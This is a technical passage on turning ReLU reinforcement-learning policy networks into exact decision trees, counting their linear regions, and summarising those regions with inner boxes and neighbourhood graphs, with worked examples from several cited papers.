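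The pruned tree is not necessarily the smallest one that gives the agent's actions. In the two-input policy, the left region consists of exactly the observations that satisfy both x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.125 and x₁ − 3x₂ ≥ 0.25, whichever triangle they are in. A tree with these two tests has only three leaves, or five nodes, and makes the same decision as the 11-node tree at every point of the square. NN2EQCDT would not produce it, because its tests come from the ReLUs, and the first ReLU switches at the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which isn't needed to describe the actions. The larger tree also gives the value of o, which the smaller one doesn't. That value matters if o sets a continuous quantity such as power, but someone who only wants to know when the agent goes left doesn't need it.

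### Policies that choose the largest output

Many agents with a short list of actions have one output per action and take the action whose output is largest. For these, the formulas alone don't give the action regions, since one still has to compare the outputs within each linear region. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, build this comparison into the tree. (A later version of the paper has the title *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*.)

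Their algorithm applies one of three rules at each node. If a ReLU is on for some observations that reach the node and off for others, the algorithm splits the node at that ReLU. If no such ReLU remains but two actions can still have the largest output, it splits the node where their outputs are equal. If only one action can have the largest output, the node becomes a leaf with that action. The algorithm uses linear programs to determine which case applies, and it creates a branch only if some observation can reach it.

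Their example network has a single hidden neuron, z = ReLU(x₁), and three outputs with the values 0.001, 0 and z. The first split is at x₁ = 0. Below it, the outputs are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the agent takes action 1. Above it, the third output equals x₁, so a second split at x₁ = 0.001 separates action 1 from action 3. The tree therefore has three leaves: action 1 for x₁ up to 0, action 1 again for x₁ from 0 to 0.001, and action 3 for larger values. Action 2 never occurs. An engineer could easily miss this in the weights of a larger network, but it is immediately visible in the tree because no leaf has that action. The first two leaves have the same action and could be merged, as in the two-input policy.

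Within one linear region, the observations at which a given action has the highest output also form a convex set, because each comparison between two outputs is a linear inequality. Each linear region therefore contains at most one piece per action. Pieces from different linear regions can together form an action region that is not convex.

In the trees that Chang and colleagues call "soft", every observation follows a single path to a single leaf. Each node computes a logistic function and compares it with 0.5, which has the same effect as comparing a weighted sum with zero. Elsewhere in the literature, "soft" can refer to trees that send each input down several branches with different weights.

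Chang and colleagues tested the conversion on two standard control tasks. MountainCar has two inputs and three actions, and CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, has four inputs and two actions. Each conversion took less than 60 seconds. The resulting trees had fewer leaves than trees that split at every neuron, and the percentage saved increased with the number of layers. The CartPole trees grew faster with network size than the MountainCar trees, which they attribute to the larger number of inputs. This fits their theoretical limit on tree size, which is polynomial in layer width only if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed, and which has the number of inputs in its exponent.

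They found that the tree was faster to verify than the network. To prove a property of the first T steps of an agent's run all at once, a solver needs a formula containing T copies of the policy. In the example above, each copy of the network requires an extra variable z and five conditions, while each copy of the tree needs only two conditions on x₁. For a MountainCar policy whose network has one hidden neuron and whose tree has three leaves, the solver could handle up to 38 steps with the network and 64 with the tree within the limit of 60,000 seconds. With a step-by-step method that approximates the set of reachable states by rectangles, the tree made verification up to 21 times faster for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for CartPole.

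These networks were small. The largest MountainCar network for which the paper gives both layer widths and verification results has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the CartPole networks in the same comparison have one or two layers of 8. In CartPole, neither the networks nor the trees allowed a single proof to cover more than 10 steps. A tree also takes longer to run when the original network has more layers. Chang and colleagues therefore propose using the tree for verification and leaving the network in control of the machine.

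### The same decomposition as a program

Another line of work finds the exact regions with software analysis. Schlüter and Nolte (2023), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, first rewrite the network as a program that uses only if-then-else branches, assignments and linear arithmetic. The first ReLU of the two-input policy becomes "if x₁ + x₂ > 0, set h₁ to x₁ + x₂, otherwise set h₁ to 0". They then run the program symbolically, with variables that hold formulas instead of numbers, and follow both sides of every branch.

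Each path ends in one linear formula, and the conditions along the path define the region where that formula applies. The layer-by-layer calculation gives the same regions and formulas. The results are stored in a Typed Affine Decision Structure, which is similar to a decision tree. *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) proposes this structure as a basis for both verifying and explaining ReLU networks.

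The two routes also share their main difficulty, which is that every branch can double the number of paths. Software analysts call this path explosion. Schlüter and Nolte describe it as a common bottleneck in practice and extend their structure to partial symbolic execution to reduce it.

### RENTT builds only the patterns that occur in data

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) limits the size of the tree in another way. Its algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), runs the training data through the network, records which activation patterns occur, and builds branches only for those patterns. It calculates the effective weights and biases of each branch as above. It doesn't need an SMT solver or a linear program to remove impossible paths, because any pattern that occurs in the data is possible.

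The paper compares RENTT with ECDT, an earlier exact conversion method by Nguyen and colleagues (2020) for ReLU networks that sort inputs into classes. The comparison uses three data sets and ten trained networks for each network size. Running time and memory use scale approximately as a power of the number of hidden neurons.

| | RENTT | ECDT |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for running time | 1.3 to 1.5 | 18.9 to 19.0 |
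| Exponent for memory | 1.7 to 1.9 | 8.6 to 8.7 |
| Time after doubling the neurons | about 2.5 to 2.8 times as long | about 500,000 times as long |

The paper extrapolates that, for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and ECDT about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. The ECDT figure should not be taken literally, because a complete tree grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a power law fitted to small networks is weak evidence about one this large. RENTT would need an estimated 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory at this size, while the computer used in the experiments had 96.

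Much of RENTT's advantage comes from building branches only for patterns that occur in the observations it is given. Suppose RENTT converts the two-input policy using observations from runs in which the agent never left the western triangle. The tree then has a single leaf, with the formula o = 0.25. This formula is correct for every observation in the triangle, including those that never occurred in the runs. A surrogate fitted to the same data could not guarantee this. But the tree has no leaf for the south and the east, the only places where the agent goes left. The paper notes that the missing branches can be added when new patterns appear. Until they are added, an observation with a new pattern has no correct leaf.

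Logemann and Veith object that trees learned from trajectories cover only what the agent has done so far. This objection therefore partly applies to RENTT. Each leaf holds for every observation with its pattern, but which patterns have leaves depends on the data. A RENTT tree is sufficient for a claim such as "the agent never goes left in this region" only if somebody has shown that its leaves cover the whole region. NN2EQCDT and the algorithm of Chang and colleagues don't have this problem, because they discard a path only after a solver has found it impossible. The running-time comparison also doesn't show how many patterns an agent's observations would produce, because none of its three data sets comes from reinforcement learning.

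RENTT covers more kinds of networks than the other methods, including convolutional and recurrent ones. Convolutional networks, which process images, often contain max-pooling layers that keep only the largest number in each small window. RENTT replaces such a layer with comparisons between pairs of numbers, six for each two-by-two window. Recurrent networks retain information from earlier inputs by feeding some of their values back into themselves at the next time step. Their trees need one level per neuron and time step, so a network with 20 recurrent neurons needs 200 levels for ten steps. The regions are then sets of observation sequences rather than sets of single observations, so even an agent that changes its behaviour after a certain event can have exact regions.

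The paper also points out gaps in the earlier theory of such conversions, including the omission of bias terms. In the two-input policy, removing the bias of 0.25 would change the output in the whole western triangle from 0.25 to exactly 0. Under the rule "left unless o is positive", the agent would then go left there, and the left region would grow from 36.6 percent of the square to about 66.7 percent.

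### What "exact" assumes

The conversion is exact if every hidden neuron's activation function is made of finitely many straight pieces. The ReLU has two, and so does the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. A smooth function such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, has no straight pieces. Several straight pieces can approximate it, but the tree then matches the approximation rather than the original network. The tree also grows quickly with the number of pieces, because each piece adds a branch. Ten neurons with two pieces each allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and ten neurons with ten pieces each allow up to ten billion.

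A smooth function at the output does not prevent an exact conversion, because one can apply it to each leaf's formula afterwards. If the two-input policy ended in a tanh, its action regions would stay the same, since tanh(o) is positive exactly when o is.

**Input limits.** If the algorithm is given limits on the inputs, its tree is guaranteed to match the network only within those limits. Suppose an engineer knows that x₁ always lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4. Both ReLUs are then always on, so the final pruning removes their tests. The tree for the action has only one test left, and the agent goes left if x₁ − 3x₂ ≥ 0.25. This is much easier to read than 11 nodes. But if a faulty sensor reports (−0.5, −0.5), x₁ − 3x₂ is 1 and the small tree gives left, whereas the network's output is 0.25 and the agent goes right. Anyone who uses a tree pruned this way should therefore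 check first that the observation is within the limits. Chang and colleagues prove equivalence for all real-valued inputs, so their trees need no such check.

**Boundary points.** A point on the line where a hidden ReLU switches can be assigned to the region on either side, because the output of a ReLU network is continuous and both regions' formulas give the same value there. For example, on the diagonal between the south and east regions of the two-input policy, both formulas reduce to 0.25 − 4x₁.

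On the boundary between actions, where o = 0, the two-input agent goes left only because of its tie-breaking rule, so the tree must use the same rule. When several outputs tie for the largest value, Chang and colleagues require the network and the tree to break the tie in the same way, for instance in favour of the lowest-numbered action. Ties can fill whole regions as well as thin lines. Without its bias, the two-input policy would have an output of exactly 0 throughout the western triangle, so the tie-breaking rule would decide the action in a quarter of the square.

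Linear programming can't handle strict inequalities such as "greater than zero", so Logemann and Veith replace them with "at least zero" and note that the case of equality then needs a separate check. For example, in the two-input policy without its bias, o = x₁ + x₂ is always positive in the north, so the agent never goes left there. But the relaxed conditions for going left there, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, are both satisfied by the points on the diagonal. Without the separate check, the algorithm would keep a leaf that no observation in the north can reach.

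A second linear program, which Logemann and Veith use for another purpose, can find such cases. It adds the same amount t to the left side of every inequality of the form "weighted sum ≤ constant" and finds the largest t, up to 1, for which they all hold. If this maximum is positive, the region has an interior. If it is zero, the region is flat, like the diagonal, and if it is negative, the region is empty.

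The proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round, so the order of operations can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network applies its weights to the observation one layer at a time, whereas the tree uses weights that the conversion has already multiplied together, so their rounding errors differ. Accordingly, the experiments with RENTT found that the tree and network agreed up to machine precision. That is sufficient almost everywhere, but if an observation lies extremely close to an action boundary, a difference in the last digit can change the chosen action from left to right. This affects Chang and colleagues' proposal that engineers verify the tree while the network controls the machine. A cautious engineer would require every verified property to hold with a small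 margin around each boundary.

Rounding can also affect how the tree is built, because linear optimisation solvers usually accept tiny violations of an inequality and may misjudge whether a very thin region is empty. Keeping an empty region only makes the tree larger than necessary, but discarding a non-empty one makes the tree wrong for some observations. In doubtful cases it is therefore safer to keep the branch or to recheck the path with a solver that uses exact fractions.

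## How many regions does a policy have?

A tree that reproduces a network's output exactly needs at least one leaf for each linear region, so the number of regions determines whether the tree is small enough to compute, let alone read. The two-input network of the previous section has four linear regions, the most that two ReLUs can produce.

### The limit for one hidden layer

If the agent has two inputs, each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line. Before anyone draws a line, the plane is one piece. The k-th line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once. These crossings divide it into at most k stretches, and each stretch cuts one existing piece in two. The k-th line therefore adds at most k pieces, and n lines produce at most

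1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2.

With three inputs the lines become planes, and with more inputs they become hyperplanes, flat sets with one dimension fewer than the space. A new hyperplane adds as many pieces as the earlier ones cut it into, so the limit R for n ReLUs and d inputs follows from smaller cases:

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

The solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

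where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the formula to Zaslavsky. A layer reaches the limit if its hyperplanes are in general position, which roughly means that a small shift of any of them would not change the count.

| ReLUs in one layer | Inputs | Most linear regions possible |
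|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 |
| 64 | 8 | about 5.1 billion |

Even a small policy network can have too many regions for a person to read. LunarLander gives its agent eight numbers, and a single layer of 64 ReLUs can divide the space of those inputs into up to 5.1 billion regions. Reading them all at one per second would take more than 160 years.

### What depth adds

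A ReLU in the second hidden layer receives the first layer's outputs instead of the observation, so it can switch on or off more than once along a straight line. Serra and colleagues show this with a single input x. Two ReLUs in the first layer compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1 − x), and one in the second layer computes ReLU(4a + 2b − 3). The second-layer ReLU is on when x is below −0.5, off from −0.5 to 0.5, and on again above 0.5. The first-layer ReLUs switch at 0 and 1, so there are four switching points and five linear regions in total. Three ReLUs in a single layer could produce at most four regions.

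The gap widens quickly in larger networks. With two inputs, the upper bound of Serra and colleagues is 529² = 279,841 regions for two layers of 32 ReLUs, against 2,081 for one layer of 64. Some network with two layers of 32 has at least 135,424 regions, according to an older lower bound they cite. A narrow early layer reduces the upper bound. If the first layer has one ReLU, the boundaries of all later ReLUs are parallel in the input space.

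### Why the bound is not the count

These formulas give the most regions that any choice of weights could produce, and a particular network can have fewer. In another example from Serra and colleagues, a network with two inputs and three layers of two ReLUs has 20 regions. The improved bound for this network is 30, and its six ReLUs have 2⁶ = 64 on/off patterns.

A large network can have far fewer regions than the upper bound allows. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, point out that, depending on the weights, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth or stay at one. They prove that, before training, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. This is expected with one hidden layer, where n ReLUs can cut a line into at most n + 1 parts, but in deep networks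 it means that most of the extra regions that depth could create do not appear. Their theory and experiments suggest that trained networks also stay far below the maximum.

No fast method is known for counting the regions of an arbitrary network exactly. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no algorithm can count the regions of every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network's function has more than one linear region. These are worst-case results, and the regions of a particular small policy may still be easy to count.

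### Regions along the path of an agent

The main measurements of regions in reinforcement learning agents come from *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues. They trained agents on four simulated tasks in which a jointed body has to run, walk or swim. They used policy networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 ReLUs in one to four hidden layers, and trained each shape five times with PPO, a standard training algorithm.

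One of the tasks, HalfCheetah, has 17 inputs. With 17 inputs, a single layer of 64 ReLUs could have about two quadrillion linear regions, so a complete list was out of the question. Cohan and colleagues counted regions along trajectories instead. They joined each observation to the next with a straight segment. Along a segment, the input of a first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate, so it passes zero at most once. The crossing points divide the segment into stretches on which the first layer is linear, and the same calculation then finds the crossing points of the next layer. From the total number of transitions between regions, R_T, they computed a density,

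ρ = R_T / (N · L),

where N is the number of neurons and L the length of the trajectory in the observation space. The count includes regions that the segments cross between two observations, although the agent never received an input there.

The measurements give only weak evidence that training packs more regions into the places where the agent spends its time, even though smaller regions would allow finer control there. Along a fixed run of the finished HalfCheetah agent, the number of transitions rose by about 50 percent over the whole of training. Along the runs that the agent produced at each stage, the density of transitions fell because the runs became longer. Cohan and colleagues also measured runs with random actions, which take the body through situations that a trained agent mostly avoids. The final density there was in the same range as on the trained agent's own path, but the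 two should have differed clearly if training had refined the policy mainly where the agent goes.

They found roughly one transition per neuron on straight lines through the origin of the input space, and this number changed little during training. This agrees with Hanin and Rolnick, though Rolnick is an author of both papers.

In further experiments, SAC, another training algorithm, gave very different densities early in training but led to the same conclusion about the finished agents. In LunarLander, which has no repeating gait, the density along the final run again rose gradually. Behaviour cloning, which trains a new network to imitate recorded runs of a finished agent, produced policies that earned similar rewards to the originals but passed through far fewer regions. The imitators also started from a different kind of random weights, so the cause of this difference is uncertain. Whatever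 the cause, two policies that perform about equally well can differ greatly in their number of linear regions, so a long list of regions is poor evidence that an agent's behaviour is complicated.

Cohan and colleagues mostly studied cyclic movement, used two training algorithms, and reported average densities rather than how density varies along a run. They did not estimate the total number of regions of any locomotion policy. Comparable later measurements are hard to find. An exact count exists for the whole policy of Logemann and Veith's solar inverter controller, but that policy is very simple and has only two regions.

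### From linear regions to action regions

Locomotion agents set continuous quantities, so two linear regions with different formulas really do prescribe different behaviour. An agent that picks from a short list of actions needs far fewer distinctions. Take a policy with one input x and 64 ReLUs,

o = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) + … + ReLU(x − 64) − 100,

that acts when o is positive and waits otherwise. The slope of o increases by one at every whole number from 1 to 64, which gives 65 linear regions, the most that 64 ReLUs in one layer can produce from one input. But o never decreases as x grows, so it passes zero only once, at about 14.64. "Act if x is above 14.64" describes the whole policy.

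An agent with three actions has, by definition, at most three action regions, but these can be badly fragmented. Each linear region can contain one piece per action, so a three-action policy with 2,081 linear regions could have up to 6,243 pieces before neighbouring pieces with the same action are merged.

Merging shortens the list, but the merged regions may no longer be convex. Stargalla and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x and y, and six ReLUs in two hidden layers. The network computes

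f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

Seven on/off patterns occur, two of them only on half-lines, so five cover an area. Yet the network uses only three formulas: 0, −x and −y. The formula −y applies wherever y is below 0 or below x. These points form a 225-degree wedge at the origin, which isn't convex. Keeping every region convex requires cutting the wedge in two, for a total of four regions. The cut can run straight down from the origin or in many other directions, so several equally short lists of regions describe the same function.

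The same thing happens if we replace each formula with an action. We can describe a convex region with flat sides using only conditions joined by "and", but the merged wedge needs an "or". One "or" is not a problem, but a region assembled from hundreds of pieces may need hundreds of them.

The published counts also depend on how each paper defines a linear region. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use, and the example has between three and seven regions depending on the definition. A claim that a policy has 40 regions is therefore incomplete without the definition used.

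### When the best policy has simple regions

So far the count has depended on the network. The task matters too, and Pokou asks when an optimal policy must have simple action regions. Suppose an agent controls a battery, observes its charge, and can wait, sell a little electricity or sell a lot. Pokou's theorem on ordered regions assumes that

- more charge never lowers the immediate reward of any action;
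- more charge now shifts the probabilities towards more charge later, whichever action the agent takes;
- the advantage of selling more over selling less never shrinks as the charge rises.

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected future reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The condition on the advantage, known as increasing differences, then says that for s₁ ≤ s₂ and a₁ ≤ a₂,

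Q*(s₂, a₂) − Q*(s₂, a₁) ≥ Q*(s₁, a₂) − Q*(s₁, a₁).

Under these assumptions, some optimal policy never switches to a lower action as the charge rises. If it sells a little at 40 percent and at 60 percent, it also sells a little at 50 percent. Each action's region is therefore an interval, and two thresholds describe the whole policy.

The result is weaker with two variables, such as the charge and the market price. The theorem then applies only to pairs of states where one is at least as high as the other in both variables. "Sell a little" might be the best action in many separate patches along the border between waiting and selling a lot, with each patch at a higher charge but a lower price than the one before. With more than one variable, the theorem therefore does not support Pokou's inference that the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to the number of actions.

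Pokou also makes the much stronger claim that the complexity of the regions does not depend on the number of state variables. The proof adds an assumption called submodularity, which is the inequality above with its sign reversed. Both inequalities can hold only if the advantage of one action over another is equal at all comparable states. In the battery example, the agent could then do the same thing at every charge, so there would be no boundary to describe. The ordered-region theorem is unaffected because it does not need submodularity.

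### Why a trained network can differ

A trained network only approximates an optimal policy. Another of Pokou's theorems shows that if an agent's estimates of Q* are off by at most ε, it can choose a different action from the optimal policy only where the best action's true value exceeds the second-best action's by 2ε or less. This is because the errors can lower the estimate for the best action by at most ε and raise the estimate for another action by at most ε.

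Suppose the battery agent can only wait or sell, and that selling becomes better than waiting at 50 percent charge. If the difference in value between the two actions grows by 0.1 for each percentage point away from that threshold, and ε is 0.5, mistakes can occur only between 40 and 60 percent. The theorem does not limit how often the agent switches between actions within that band, so the trained policy could have a dozen thresholds there instead of the optimal policy's one, and most of them would barely reduce its reward.

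The theorem also requires one ε that bounds the error in every state. Errors may not be small at observations the agent rarely met in training, such as temperatures above 35 °C for the faulty thermostat. The theorem is only a rough guide for PPO agents, because PPO trains the policy network directly rather than deriving actions from estimates of Q*. Many tasks also don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. It is hard to say which of two postures of a running body is "higher", and increasing differences is a condition on Q*, which nobody knows before solving the task.

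Pokou tested the theory on synthetic policies with two state variables, not on trained networks. Even if a task's optimal policy is guaranteed to have simple regions, an engineer still has to check the trained policy.

### Image inputs

An agent that sees images has one input per pixel, so even a small grey image of 84 by 84 pixels gives it 7,056 inputs. If a layer has no more ReLUs than the agent has inputs, the formula for one hidden layer sums every C(n, j), which gives 2ⁿ, so every on/off pattern can occur. With 64 ReLUs, there can be about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ regions. A computer listing a million per second would take about 585,000 years to list them all. Convolutional layers reuse the same weights across the image, which restricts their hyperplanes and may lower the limit, but they also tend to have far more than 64 ReLUs.

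A shallower network would not lower the limit. Serra and colleagues proved that when there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, a single layer can have more regions than the same number of ReLUs spread evenly over several layers. Cohan and colleagues cite a limit on the average number of regions before training, but it is also very large, because it is the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, which is 7,056 here.

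The number of regions along a straight line between two images, however, depends mainly on the number of neurons, so one can find the regions that an image agent passes through in a recorded run, or the region around a single frame. A complete list is realistic only for policies with few inputs, or for policies so simple that almost none of the possible regions exist. To fully map an agent that plays from images, an engineer would first have to replace the pixels with a few measured quantities, such as the positions and speeds of the objects on the screen, and train a policy on those.

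## How can regions in many dimensions be read?

A policy with very few regions can still be hard to read if it has many inputs. A reader can draw the regions on paper when there are two inputs, but not when there are ten, and the exact description of a region is then a list of inequalities that usually involve all ten inputs.

### The exact description

Each ReLU contributes one inequality to a linear region. A policy with ten inputs and 64 ReLUs therefore needs up to 64 inequalities per region, each with ten weights and a constant, or up to 704 numbers in total. Some of the inequalities may be redundant, just as "T below 30" is redundant if "T below 19" is also required. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) so treats the number of neurons as the maximum number of faces a region can have, not the usual number.

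*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) uses such lists to explain single decisions of learned control policies. The method takes the linear region around the current observation and adds the conditions under which the chosen action scores highest. It then removes any inequality that the others already imply. To check an inequality, it uses a linear program to find the largest value the left side can reach while all the others hold. The inequality is redundant if that value is within its limit.

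They call the resulting explanations "arguably not very satisfying", because the constraints are too numerous and complex. Pruning shortens the list, but each remaining inequality still combines many inputs. An engineer learns little about x₁ alone from 0.3x₁ − 1.2x₂ + … ≤ 0.7, since the value of x₁ at which the condition fails depends on the other nine inputs. Woods and colleagues suggest training networks with many zero weights, so that each inequality involves only a few inputs.

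Woods and colleagues also consider describing a region by its corners, from which a reader can take the lowest and highest value of each input. A box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners. They give 2ᴰ as the upper limit for any polytope in D dimensions, but some polytopes have more. An octagon, for example, has eight corners in two dimensions, where the limit would be four. Two linear programs per input, or 20 for ten inputs, find the same ranges without the corners. The more serious problem is that the ranges are not independent. An input may be able to reach its highest value only when another input is low.

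### The largest box inside a region

Logemann and Veith replace each polytope with its inner box, the largest box that fits inside it. In ten dimensions, a box has only 20 bounds, and its intervals are independent of one another.

To find the box, write the region as Ax ≤ b, with one row of A for each inequality. Let l be the box's lower corner and s the list of its side lengths. The problem is then to

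maximise ln s₁ + ln s₂ + … + ln s_d

subject to Al + A⁺s ≤ b,

where d is the number of inputs and A⁺ is A with every negative entry replaced by zero. The volume of the box is the product of its sides, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum without changing which box is largest.

The condition keeps the whole box inside the region. Over a box, a weighted sum is largest at the corner where every input with a positive weight is at its upper end and every input with a negative weight is at its lower end. If that corner satisfies the inequality, all the others do too. So each inequality needs only one condition, whereas checking every corner of a ten-dimensional box would take 1,024. The logarithms make the problem non-linear, although Logemann and Veith call it a linear program. Behroozi (2019), in *Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets*, derives an equivalent form and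 points out that it is convex, so standard solvers can find the best box efficiently.

Logemann and Veith illustrate the method with a region in two dimensions:

−x + 3y ≤ 10, x − 3y ≤ 10, −2x − y ≤ 10, 2x + y ≤ 10.

This is a parallelogram centred on the origin, and the largest box has the same centre. If p is half the box's width and q half its height, the conditions become p + 3q ≤ 10 and 2p + q ≤ 10. The product pq is largest when both are equalities, at p = 4 and q = 2. The box runs from −4 to 4 in x and from −2 to 2 in y, so its area is 8 × 4 = 32.

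In the parallelogram, x − 3y and 2x + y each range from −10 to 10. The determinant of their coefficients is 1·1 − (−3)·2 = 7, so the area is 20 · 20 / 7 = 400/7, or about 57.1. The box fills 56 percent of the region.

Logemann and Veith report an area of 53.88 and a share of 59.4 percent. These figures probably come from random sampling. An older version of the software library they cite for volumes, tulip-control's *Source code for polytope.polytope*, scatters random points over the smallest box around a polytope, using 500 points in two dimensions, and counts how many land inside the polytope. The box here has an area of 97.96, so 275 hits out of 500 would give 53.88.

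### What the box leaves out

The inner box lies entirely within the region but doesn't cover all of it. The point (5, −1) satisfies all four inequalities and lies outside the box. The point (5, 1) also lies outside the box, but it isn't in the region, because 2·5 + 1 = 11, which breaks one of the inequalities. A reader who has only the box's two intervals can't tell these cases apart, because the intervals don't show that x can go above 4 if y is low enough.

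One can also draw the smallest box *around* a region. *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023) does this for a small classifier of flowers, and notes that such a summary is in tension with representing the region faithfully. For the parallelogram, this outer box runs from −5.71 to 5.71 in x and from −4.29 to 4.29 in y. It contains both (5, −1) and (5, 1). About 42 percent of the box lies outside the region, so a formula that holds throughout the region may not hold throughout the box. But any observation outside the box is also outside the region. An engineer who has both the inner and outer boxes therefore needs the exact inequalities only for observations that lie between them.

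The inner box can fit much worse in higher dimensions. If a ten-dimensional region consisted of five independent copies of the parallelogram, its inner box would fill 0.56⁵, or 5.5 percent. Take instead ten inputs that are never negative and add up to at most 1. The largest box lets each input range from 0 to 0.1, and it fills

10! / 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.036 percent

of the region. These shares look worse than they sometimes are, because shortening each of ten intervals by only a tenth already removes 65 percent of the volume. In this example, though, the loss is real. One input could be as high as 0.9 with the others near zero, and nobody would guess that from the box.

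Inputs that move together cause a similar problem. Suppose two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a region requires them to differ by no more than 0.01. The region is a thin diagonal strip, and its inner box is a square with sides of 0.01, which fills half a percent of it. Regions take on this shape if an engineer excludes impossible inputs by adding a constraint to the conversion that neighbouring voltages never differ by much, though the constraint also makes the regions more realistic. A tilted box would fit better. Behroozi cites a theorem that every convex polygon contains a rectangle, in some orientation, that covers at least half of it. But the sides of a tilted box depend on combinations of inputs, which the box was meant to avoid.

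Several boxes can cover more of a region than one box can. Torrisi, Bemporad and Filippi (2003), whose method Logemann and Veith use, aimed in *Inner and Outer Approximations of Polytopes Using Boxes* to fill a polytope recursively with few boxes and little volume left over. In the parallelogram, the first box leaves four triangles, and the largest box in each covers half of it. These five boxes cover 78 percent of the region. Another twelve, one in each remaining triangle, bring the total to 89 percent, but a reader might well prefer the four inequalities to 17 boxes. Logemann and Veith consider adding boxes in this way but point out that the overview becomes more complex, because several boxes then stand for one region.

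To explain one decision, an engineer can instead require the box to contain the current observation o by adding the condition l ≤ o ≤ l + s. For the observation (5, −1), the best such box runs from about −4.17 to 5 in x and from −1.67 to 0 in y. It covers only 27 percent of the region but, unlike the larger box, it applies to this decision.

### A graph of neighbouring regions

A list of boxes doesn't show how regions connect, so Logemann and Veith build a neighbourhood graph from the tree that their conversion algorithm, NN2EQCDT, produces. Each node is a region, and an edge joins two regions that share at least one boundary point. A node's size shows its region's volume, and an edge's thickness shows how much the action formulas of the two regions differ. Each node also stores its region's inequalities, inner box and action formula. The graph can be drawn in two dimensions however many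 inputs the policy has.

The two-input policy with the triangles north, east, south and west would have four nodes of equal size. All four triangles meet at the centre, so this rule joins every pair and gives six edges, even though north and south touch only at the centre. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) finds neighbours by reversing one inequality at a time, which gives only the four edges between triangles that share a side. The choice of rule matters much more with many inputs. In a ten-dimensional grid of boxes, an interior box touches 59,048 others but shares a full side with only 20.

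Woods and colleagues use neighbouring regions to shorten explanations. To explain why the agent did not take some other action, they first check whether that action is possible elsewhere in the same linear region. If it isn't, they switch one ReLU at a time, then two, and so on, until they find a region where it is possible. The explanation then lists only the inequalities that separate the two regions. In the worst case, this search must check every region of the network. It finds the region with the fewest switched ReLUs, which may not be the one that requires the smallest change in the observation.

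The node sizes can also be inaccurate if the volumes are estimated by sampling. The older library code samples 10,000 points for any region with four or more inputs. For example, the region where ten nonnegative inputs add up to at most 1 fills about one part in 3.6 million of the box around it. There is a 99.7 percent chance that all 10,000 points would miss this region, and its estimated volume would then be zero.

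Logemann and Veith test the graph on a version of MountainCar in which the agent sets a continuous force. Because position and velocity are the only inputs, they can also draw the policy directly as flat pieces above a plane, with the force as the height. They mark one run of the agent in both pictures. In the graph, the run starts at node 40 and passes through node 2, which is the low piece in the drawing. It crosses node 26, a steep piece, and continues on the upper levels to the large node 19, where the car reaches the goal and collects the only high reward. A second set of edges shows how often the run crossed from one region to the next.

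On this run, the policy applies a low force, goes through a quick transition, and then applies a high force. This could be the usual solution to the task, in which a car too weak to climb the hill directly first backs up the opposite slope to gain speed. To check this, a reader has to look up the formulas, because the node numbers don't show which way the agent pushes.

### Does edge thickness show abrupt changes?

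Logemann and Veith intend thick edges to mark places where the agent's control changes suddenly. For neighbouring formulas a·x + c and b·x + d, they form the vectors (a, c) and (b, d) and compute

distance = 1 − |cos α|,

where α is the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors are parallel and 1 if they are perpendicular.

The output of a ReLU network is continuous, however, so it cannot jump at a boundary. Instead, the slope changes, which is how strongly the output responds to a further change in the observation. When a single ReLU switches, the formulas on either side of the boundary differ by a multiple of that ReLU's input, which is zero on the boundary. In the two-input policy, switching on the first ReLU adds x₁ + x₂ to the formula, whether the agent crosses from south to east or from west to north. This makes the policy convenient for testing the distance.

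| Crossing | Change in the weights of x₁ and x₂ | Length of this change | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| South to east | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| West to north | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.83 |
| North to east | (−2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.55 |
| West to south | (−2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.91 |

The first two crossings change the slope by the same amount, but their distances are 0.10 and 0.83. The edge between west and north is also thicker than the edge between north and east, where the slope changes twice as much.

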